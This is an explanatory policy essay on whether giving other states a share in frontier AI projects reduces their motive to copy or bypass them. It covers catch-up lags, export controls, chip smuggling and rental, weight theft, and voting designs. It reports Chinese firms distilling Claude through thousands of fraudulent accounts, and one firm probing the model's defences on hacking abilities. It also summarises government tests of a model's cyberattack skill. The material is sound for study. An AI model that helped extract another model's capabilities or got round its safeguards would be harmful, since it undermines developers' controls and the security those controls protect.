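# Does wider international participation in AI development make other states less likely to copy or bypass frontier systems?

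## What exactly is being claimed?

A frontier system is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, together with the computing power and staff needed to build it. A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build such systems, and most other countries rent them. Some writers on AI governance think this arrangement endangers the leaders as well as everyone else, because a country with no stake in the leading project has good reason to build a rival to it, steal it or bypass it. They propose participation, meaning any share in a leading project that outsiders receive. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) argues that countries outside the project should "actively benefit from the arrangement", especially those that might otherwise steal the technology or cut corners on safety to catch up.

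Whether participation would have that effect depends on what the share consists of, what counts as copying, and which countries one has in mind.

### Who builds these systems, and with what

A developer needs chips, data and engineers. The first and most expensive stage of training feeds a model billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Staying at the front costs far more than developing one system. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic, a leading American developer, spent about $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, and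 $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some serious developers spend much less. Two Chinese firms, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent about $314 million in the first nine months of 2025 and about $312 million in the first six, respectively.

The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows how few places have all the ingredients for frontier AI. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, and China had 15%. Yet the leaders cannot do without some foreign suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese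 company TSMC makes the chips; each has at least 80% of its market.

That leaves a large and varied group of middle powers, states with economic or technical weight, none of which can match the United States or China on its own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines them as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but whose markets, regional influence or regulations give them some leverage over how others use the models.

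A copier would most want the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Whoever holds them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Some developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that the producer of an open-weight model cannot later revoke access to it or see what people do with it.

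Distillation copies a model's abilities without access to its weights, so it works even when those weights are secret. A developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have managed this with as few as 1,000 examples. Because the student needs a teacher to imitate, distillation cannot by itself surpass the best existing model.

Export controls are laws that restrict the sale or transfer of chips, models or know-how to foreigners. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) trace how American controls expanded from chips to model weights and then to access to running models. In October 2022 the US tightened controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. A January 2025 rule extended the controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the next administration withdrew it that May, before its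 main obligations took effect. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models.

### Degrees of participation

The weakest form of participation is consultation. The United Nations (2026) convened governments in Geneva in July 2026 for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where its scientific panel was to present its findings. Governments can give their views at such a meeting, but developers don't have to act on them.

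Paid access lets a country use the system. Most countries have this now, and Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers should seek more of it. However, the supplier can withdraw it. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI", government-backed capacity to develop and use AI in a country's own interest. Chatham House warns that aligning with one superpower is a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access for a long time.

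The next form of participation is a share of income. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe a global fund, or a bond-like instrument, that would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends out internationally. Recipients could spend the money as they pleased, but they would still have no part in making the technology, which is some governments' whole complaint.

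An outsider that owns part of a project loses money when the project does. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that private companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI able to do essentially all the economically useful work that people do) and that people and institutions around the world be encouraged to own shares in them. Shares need not include voting rights, however. In Forethought's plan, for example, companies may buy equity, but only countries may vote.

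A member's influence depends on the voting rules as well as its share of the votes. Under the same plan, the United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. Releasing the weights, deploying a model or changing its basic aims would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States would therefore need other members' votes on those questions, but on few others.

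The strongest form of participation is joint development, in which several countries contribute money, engineers and sites and build the system together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes this for countries other than the two leaders, citing CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Airbus, the European aircraft maker, as precedents. However, joint development without the leader is a rival project, so it counts as the fullest form of participation only when the leader takes part.

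### What an outsider can do instead

A state that has no share, or thinks its share is too small, can try to build a domestic system or join others in building one. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* estimates that an allied frontier project would cost roughly $500 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the two producers is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. Most programmes called sovereign AI adapt an existing model to a national language or a public service, for a few million dollars a model, so they shouldn't be counted as attempts to copy the frontier.

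Adopting somebody else's model is cheaper, and usually legal. Ukraine built its national language model on Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, according to a Ukrainian contribution to a Tony Blair Institute report. ORF Middle East, a think tank, judged in May 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were good enough for most business uses at a fraction of the price of American ones. A country that does this has copied nothing, but the leader has lost influence over it, which may be what the leader objects to.

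Distillation takes little more than a customer account. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that developers may struggle to protect a widely deployed model from imitation.

A state or firm that wants to train its own models may need chips that export controls prevent it from buying. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compared customs records and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, though errors in the records could explain part of it.

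The last method is stealing the weights. A successful thief gets the whole model for a tiny fraction of its training cost. However, the thief still needs chips to run it, and the copy immediately starts to become outdated.

Building, distilling and stealing can all lead to replication, which means having a system of comparable ability. Buying forbidden chips is circumvention, which means getting a frontier system's benefits or inputs despite the leader's restrictions. An offer that discourages one of these activities may not discourage another. For example, a government satisfied with its share might give up plans for a national model while its companies keep distilling.

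### The wish to copy and the ability to copy

Participation could reduce other states' wish to copy frontier systems or their ability to do so, and the arguments for the two have little in common. On the wish to copy, Clare and colleagues suggest that sharing benefits could make "losing" an AI race seem less damaging. The ability to copy depends on chips, money, skilled people and knowledge, and participation can easily increase it. Clare and colleagues also warn that sharing the resources for development could spread powerful technology with military uses. The table sets out what one might expect from each degree of participation before looking at any evidence.

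| Degree of participation | Possible effect on the wish to copy | Possible effect on the ability to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Slight | Almost none |
| Paid access | Weaker need for a domestic model, while access lasts | Supplies outputs for distillation |
| Share of income | Softens the economic loss from being behind | Adds money that could fund a rival system |
| Ownership | Gives the outsider something to lose | Adds money, and perhaps inside information |
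| Votes | Eases the fear of a cut-off, if the votes can block one | Little, unless voting requires technical briefings |
| Joint development | Makes the leading system partly the outsider's own | Trains its engineers and may put weights within reach, but ties up staff and chips |

Nearly everything in the right-hand column raises a state's ability to copy or bypass frontier systems. The main exception is that a joint project ties up staff and chips. Proposals that promise to lower ability generally do so by attaching a condition to the share. Forethought would have members ban frontier training outside the project, and would give non-members cheap access and some equity only if they stopped training frontier models themselves. If such a bargain held, the ban would restrain states, and the share would be their reason for accepting it. A fair test has to separate the two, since a state might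 accept the share and quietly ignore the ban.

Who receives the offer also matters. Allies have little reason to fear attack by the leader, but they may well fear losing access. Most middle powers could not build a frontier system on any terms, so their preferences show mainly in whose models they adopt. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) presents benefit-sharing chiefly as a way to bring in states that are not at the forefront, and these states give up the least by accepting restraint.

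The claim is harder to defend for rivals than for allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) offers an indirect argument that an American project that included allies might frighten an adversary less than a purely national one, because no single leader could secretly decide on a surprise attack. If so, allied participation could calm a rival that receives no share in the project. Evidence that allies are content would not show whether this is true.

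Firms also need to be considered separately from states, because private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. A company that distils a competitor's model does it to make money, and a dividend paid to its government would not change that incentive unless the government chose to restrict distillation in return.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Comparing how many states inside and outside a shared project went on to build, copy or steal frontier systems would be hard to interpret, because leaders tend to admit states they already trust. The American rule of January 2025 gave preferential access to eighteen close allies. Under Forethought's plan, the founding members would be the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of English-speaking countries, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China is left out of the founding group on the presumption that Washington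 would refuse, though it would be welcome to apply later.

Suppose a householder gives spare keys to two neighbours she has known for twenty years, and neither ever breaks in. It would be odd to conclude that handing out keys prevents burglary, since she gave them to people who were never going to burgle the house.

Comparing members with outsiders can be very misleading. Suppose that, whatever the leader did, one of its ten allies and six of ten other states would build rival systems. The leader admits only the allies. An observer comparing the two groups might credit participation with preventing five rival systems, even though it prevented none. The observed difference between the groups is the true effect of membership on the members plus the difference that would have existed anyway. Nobody can observe the second difference directly, because nobody sees what the members would have done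 if the leader had left them out.

The bias can also run the other way. A leader may offer the best terms to the states most able to cause trouble, such as those that control a step in chipmaking. Members would then look more inclined to compete than outsiders, even if the offer had restrained them considerably.

The comparison is further complicated by countries that lack the money, power supply or engineers to build a frontier system, since they will not build one whether or not they have a share in international development. Counting them as successes for participation confuses a lack of means with a lack of desire. Theft is even harder to count because skilled thieves leave no record of it.

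The more useful cases are those where a state's position changed for reasons that had little to do with its own ambitions, such as a sudden cut-off that affected allies and non-allies alike, or a new government in the leading country that reversed an earlier offer. Researchers can then compare the same state before and after the change. Even that comparison needs care, because a programme announced after a cut-off may have been in preparation for years.

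## How quickly do others catch up with frontier AI, and by what routes?

The harder a frontier system is to copy, the stronger a motive a country or company needs to copy it. In 2026 several Chinese firms came within a year of the frontier with far smaller budgets than the leading developers had. Whether any of them reached it is disputed, but most of the evidence suggests that none did.

### How far behind the followers are

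Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures China's lag on a given day as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It never fell below four months, and it was fourteen months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, an OpenAI model from March 2023.

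Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of only four months between January and May 2026. That is surprisingly short, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the lags for open-weight and Chinese models should be similar. Much of the difference probably comes from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Because every score on the index has a margin of error, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a generous threshold. When it required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

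CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields, including hacking, software engineering and mathematics. It combined the results using a method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between them. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as high.

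Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found a much smaller gap, with the best American and Chinese models just 2.7% apart in performance, according to Caixin Global (2026). A gap in performance can be tiny even when the gap in time is large. On one mathematics competition in CAISI's set, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. When the weaker model scores this close to the maximum, the test can't show how much better the stronger model is.

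The evidence was mixed on whether Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, fully closed the gap with the best US models. K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to a count in scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

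Government testers then tried K3 on hacking, and it did considerably worse. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI tested it on a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 was also tested on 41 real flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Hacking is only one field, but these results make parity with the best American models seem unlikely.

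### Why the estimates disagree

Developers know what is in public benchmarks, so they can tune a model to them, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 show a similar pattern. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with American models two months old. On a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI committed to its list of tests beforehand, so it is less likely to have picked tests because the Chinese model did badly on them.

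All these estimates also compare publicly available models. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, so the true lag is probably longer than the measured one.

A single unusual model can also change the estimated lag a lot. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking when it appeared in April 2026, so a follower's lag depends heavily on whether it is measured against Mythos or the trend. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute puts open-weight models' lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, updated in October 2026, puts it at six to seven months.

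A seven-month lag means that a Chinese model matches what the Americans had seven months ago. Matching what they have today may take more or less time, depending on how quickly each side improves. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could grow to nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Six to nine months seems a reasonable estimate for general ability, with the upper end more suitable for performance on private tests.

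### Published ideas and falling costs

The simplest way to catch up is to read what the leaders publish. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Competitors also learn from seeing that a method works, because they can then invest in it with much more confidence. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors had reasoning models within months, and some used several times less computing.

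Published research helps everyone, including the leaders, who read their rivals' papers. Even a firm that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

Meanwhile, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability is falling, as a rough calculation from the data behind Epoch AI's index illustrates. GPT-4 scores 126 and took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scores 133 and took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many.

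Other pairs of models make the fall look far steeper. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, scores 147 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Less than seven months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with less than an eightieth of that. But the figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the model was inefficient for its size, so much of the apparent progress is probably due to xAI's waste. These figures also leave out the experiments that come before the final training run. MiniMax and Z.ai, two of the cheaper Chinese developers, still use much more computing on experiments than on their final training runs.

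Open weights remove even these costs. Moonshot has already paid to develop K3, so a country that downloads it pays only for the chips to run it.

### Distillation

Distillation is the best documented of the disputed routes, mainly because Anthropic has published counts of it. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese firms of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query its model Claude. Anthropic published a second count in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which named seven firms, including Xiaomi and SenseTime, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

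| Firm | Exchanges with Claude, February disclosure | Exchanges with Claude, September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named again |

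Anthropic is accusing its own competitors here, and it has long campaigned for the export controls that these figures help to justify. But US government agencies have made similar accusations. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) describes an alert of 8 September in which the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese firms and accused them of systematically mining American models since 2024, including those of OpenAI, Google and xAI. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) noted that American export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation.

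The number of exchanges shows how much the firms wanted Claude's answers, but it doesn't measure how much they gained from them. An open experiment with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which scored 79.8% on a hard mathematics test, gives some idea of the gain. After researchers trained other models on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) scored 72.6% on the test, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. So a fairly large student model acquires most of its teacher's ability at a narrow task, but a very small one does not. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

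Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation makes a follower's computing power go several times further, but not ten times. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reaches a similar estimate by a different method. The United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power. Based on computing power alone, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind, but it is about six and a half months behind. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which is equivalent to giving Chinese firms four times as many chips. If that is even roughly right, selling access to a model helps competitors more than most forms of participation would.

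Copiers also switch quickly to new models. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But defences can limit what they copy. Infobae reports that Z.ai first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, found its defences too hard to get past, and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

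Distillation reduces the need for chips but doesn't remove it. China makes about a fiftieth as much AI computing power as the United States, according to 80,000 Hours, which expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing by the end of 2027. Chinese firms buy some of these chips legally. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards of a type that is normally used for games and design and falls just under the limits in the export rules.

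Others arrive by smuggling. One network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips under a false brand name.

Renting is the larger channel and is mostly legal. American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips in data centres abroad. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, and most of the other rented computing is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia carrying training data in suitcases full of hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 servers they had rented there, then fly home with the model.

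Governments can make these routes harder to use. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits for AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved elsewhere, and export permits don't restrict the rental of chips that stay in the country.

### People and secrets

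Engineers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned to China from the United States. Most of the movement, though, is toward the United States. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions.

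Pay is one reason. Qian estimates that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do. Epoch AI looked only at early-career researchers, adjusted for the cost of living, and still found that OpenAI and Anthropic paid about twice as much as DeepSeek. Chinese laboratories also have fewer chips for their staff to experiment with. But counting people may understate what Chinese laboratories learn, since one well-placed person can bring home an idea that took hundreds of people to find.

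Theft is less well documented. In the clearest public case, American prosecutors charged Google engineer Linwei Ding in 2024 with taking confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. A jury later convicted him. The files would have helped someone build the computing systems for training a frontier model, but they did not contain a model, and anyone using them would still have needed chips and money.

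### Catching up is not leading

Reading papers and distilling the leader's models take a follower to roughly where the leader was when the copying began. To get ahead, a follower has to discover better methods than the leader's, which is expensive because it takes many experiments. AI laboratories use most of their computing on experiments, and Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI concludes that better efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage, though a breakthrough could change this. The leaders can also use their best models to speed up their own research while withholding them from anyone who would distil them.

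As a result, any country can have a model as good as the best one with published weights, though the leaders' models are some way ahead. This minimum rises whenever somebody publishes the weights of a better model, and it doesn't fall again, because nobody can recall the copies. Open models are already good enough to matter commercially. DeepSeek's R1 caused a panic in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They consider K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, however, capable of many of the same coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

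K3's ability may also be high enough to matter for security. In one of ten attempts, it completed the whole attack on the simulated network, which had no active defenders. AISI, the British institute, therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to repair weaknesses with the best closed models before open models of similar ability arrive without the same safeguards. A lead of a few months can help defenders a great deal, even though it doesn't prevent anyone from eventually having the technology.

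### Why firms copy

Businesses that switch to Chinese models mostly do it to save money. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build the same website for an imaginary coffee shop. The site cost $48.99 to build with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model. Its founder, Ben Cera, said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have also adopted Chinese models, running them on local servers.

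These American companies want lower prices, which the leading developers can offer, and none seems to want independence from America. OpenAI's budget model, GPT 5.6 Luna, built the coffee website for $4.35. CAISI also found that the Chinese price advantage shrinks among models of similar ability. Depending on the test, DeepSeek V4 ranged from 53% cheaper than a small OpenAI model to 41% more expensive.

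China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so they cannot match the leaders' research budgets. Distilling the leaders' models gives them a product they can sell at a low price or give away to win users. Cheaper access to Claude would not remove this motive, because a competitor gains little from being a customer except more answers to train on. An equity stake large enough to make the competitor care about Anthropic's profits might remove it, but nobody has tried that.

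### What cheap copying does to the case for participation

Suppose that having its own system is worth $10 billion to a government with no share in the leader's project, but only $2 billion if it has a share. If the system costs $15 billion, the government won't build it in either case. At $6 billion, it will build the system only if it has no share. At $500 million, it will build the system either way. Participation therefore affects the decision only when the cost is between $2 billion and $10 billion.

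For AI, this suggests that participation can do very little to stop countries from obtaining last year's abilities, because a government with even slight interest can download them for almost nothing. Nearly every country is unable to afford a new frontier system, so giving those countries a share doesn't prevent them from building one either. Participation could change the decisions only of the few states that could afford to compete at the frontier and those that could get a nearly current system through distillation and rented chips.

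For this last group, the cost depends partly on enforcement. Export permits and better defences against distillation raise it, possibly enough that a share in the leader's project would change their decision. This supports combining participation with controls, though the argument is weaker for firms when the share goes to their government.

Cheap copying also lowers the value of what the leader has to offer. A government considering a share will compare it with the free model it could download instead. If the offer is only seven-month-old technology, the government has no reason to give anything up for it. But the free model may also satisfy a government that would otherwise have built its own. In that case, the leader loses a customer but avoids a rival without sharing anything.

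## Why would a share in the leader's project weaken the motive to copy it?

A government might want its own frontier system because it doesn't trust anyone else to keep supplying technology it needs, because it wants the profits, or because it fears what a foreign government could do with a system that nobody else can match. A share in the leader's project weakens the motive to build only if it provides what the government wants. For example, a dividend does little for a government that fears attack, and a vote is not much use to one that mainly wants cheap software for its hospitals.

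No government has tried any of the larger proposals for sharing frontier AI, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

### Using the system without building one

A country that can use the leader's system has less need to build its own. Ho and colleagues propose a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership between governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it to members. It is modelled partly on Gavi, an alliance that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poor countries. They point out that private developers may neglect some languages and regions, or charge more than many countries can afford. A government might start a national model simply because nobody sells what it needs, and a supplier that met that need would remove that reason.

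More tentatively, Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative could offer its technology as a reward for joining an AI agreement, such as one restricting military uses. The technology would have to be close to the frontier to be worth more than models anyone can download for free, but models near the frontier also do the most harm if a member leaks or misuses them. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest that the Collaborative may need to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. Doing so would make the Collaborative safer, but it would leave out some of the states most likely to build a rival system.

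Some supporters of sharing want it to help recipients develop more AI of their own. Dennis and colleagues, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe a case for sharing based on "technological self-determination", a country's ability to develop and regulate technology in its own interests. On this view, rich countries should subsidise computing power and training so that poorer ones depend on them less. Few recipients would get near the frontier, but there is no reason to expect such a programme to make them less interested in trying.

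### Owning part of the leader

Shareholders lose money when a competitor takes their company's customers. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that rival states should be free to invest in the first AGI company and share in its profits and control. He thinks this might make them somewhat less willing to run a risky race against it.

How much a share weakens the motive to copy depends on its size. Suppose a state could earn $20 billion from a copy of the leader's system, and the copy would cost the leader $50 billion in profits. A state that owned 10% of the leader would lose $5 billion on its shares and still gain $15 billion overall. It would need to own more than 40% before copying lost it money. Bostrom suggests a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. At that limit, financial self-interest prevents copying only if the leader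 loses more than five times what the copier gains.

A developer that gives away a copied model may earn little from it while taking many customers from the leader. A government that owned a fifth of the leader's shares would then have a good reason to discourage its own companies from giving away copies.

Bostrom also hopes to influence individuals, because politicians and business people who had invested their own money in the company would have a personal reason to oppose hostile action against it. This would probably work better in countries where investors have some influence over security policy.

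Existing foreign ownership is a weak test of the idea. Bostrom points out that foreigners can already own part of two leading American developers, Alphabet and Meta, because both are publicly traded. Chinese companies have kept competing with both. But nobody has offered Beijing a large stake with legal protection against seizure, so this is at most evidence that small holdings scattered among private investors do very little to weaken the motive to copy.

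### Having a say in what the system does

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, argue that the pressure to race comes partly from how hard it is to share control. If only the builder of a powerful system can decide how people first use it, anyone who wants a say has to try to build one first. A system that several parties could direct together would ease this pressure. Critch and Krueger suggest designing AI to account for the beliefs and values of several users at once.

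*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) made a similar argument about two nations deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI system together. If they can't agree on what the system should do, each may prefer to build its own. Joint control is therefore most attractive to governments that already want similar things. A government that expects its partners to outvote it on everything important gains little from voting, unless it can block decisions.

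Control matters most to governments that expect AGI to change the balance of power suddenly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what might happen if the first AGI project quickly developed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The project might be able to disarm other countries and stop them from developing similar systems, which would make it a de facto world government. Governments that saw this coming might steal the model weights, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or attack the project's data centres. Forethought admits that nobody knows how fast AGI would improve, but a government could act on the danger without being certain of it.

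Dividends would do almost nothing to calm this fear. The power to block dangerous decisions would do more, and Forethought's plan gives America's allies some of that power. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an international project can achieve most of its benefits if other countries have real influence over a few decisions and the United States runs everything else.

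The voting rules might weaken the motive to copy the project by giving smaller founders a say in how it is run. Major decisions need the consent of two-thirds of the nine founding members, so any four can block one. The eight founders other than the United States together own only 15% of the project, an average of less than 2% each, so this rule gives them far more power than their shares do. It covers deployment, which company develops the models, and whether a country outside the project still qualifies for benefits. The United States therefore couldn't cut off a country on its own without breaking the agreement. The plan tries to prevent such a breach with measures such as shut-off switches in the data centres.

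The United States could also block any major decision, because these need two-thirds of the votes and it would hold 52%. Its allies could stop it from deploying a model they thought dangerous but couldn't make it deploy one they thought useful, so their votes would protect them well against misuse of the system but give them a much weaker claim to its benefits.

Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. Instead, it would offer countries outside the project large benefits and believable promises to respect their sovereignty. So China, which perhaps has the most to fear from an American-led project, might have to rely on those promises even if Canada had a vote.

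### Influence without votes

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes an American-led project with allies and private companies that gives allies less formal power, because he worries that joint voting would cause deadlock or leave Washington outvoted. The United States would probably consult its allies and then decide. He compares the project to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and have limited access, while the United States gets the aircraft's advanced capabilities first.

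Allies would still have influence because they could leave the project. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan host much of the chip supply chain, and Britain and Canada have AI researchers. Together with countries that have plenty of cheap energy, they could in principle build a system without the United States. Belfield thinks this would be very much a second choice for them, partly because the East Asian allies depend on America for their defence. Even so, the possibility might persuade Washington to treat them well.

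The prospect of a share could also encourage a government to start a rival project, if only to get better terms. An ally's share is secure partly because the ally could build a rival system. If it gives up that ability completely, the leader has less reason to listen to it. Forethought includes the threat of an "Airbus for AGI" among the ways other countries could push the United States into an agreement.

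### Making defeat less costly

A government may enter a race it will probably lose if it thinks losing would be disastrous. Participation could make losing less frightening, even for a government that has no immediate use for the technology. Dennis and colleagues explain that a country may do better to cut its own AI spending than to gamble on a race with one winner, if it trusts the leader to share its profits and useful technologies. Ho and colleagues think a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI could have a similar effect, because a country that fell behind would be less vulnerable to whoever was ahead.

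A country that falls behind in AI can lose money, security or both, and a government is much easier to compensate for lost money than for lost security. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Michel Justen (2024) distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Money and supervised access to a model are usually benefits, because they leave the balance of power between donor and recipient roughly unchanged. Model weights, offensive military technology and a veto over deployment give the recipient power. Justen thinks the United States may have to share power if it wants another state to give up something as important as an advanced AI programme.

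If he is right, the offers that are easiest for the leader to make will mostly attract countries that had little to give up. To attract a serious competitor, the leader would have to offer something that also made that competitor more dangerous. Promises not to attack might avoid this problem, since they can reassure a competitor without strengthening it. But they will do little to reassure a competitor that expects the leader to break them after winning.

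### Losing the benefits by building

A country could accept a share and still build its own system, but a leader can discourage this by withdrawing the share from any country that does. Under Forethought's plan, a country outside the project is "in good standing" if it hasn't trained a model above a certain size without permission and hasn't launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. Countries in good standing receive part of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, and assurances about their sovereignty. Members cut countries that aren't in good standing out of AI-related trade. The threat of exclusion could matter more than the share to a country whose economy depended on that trade.

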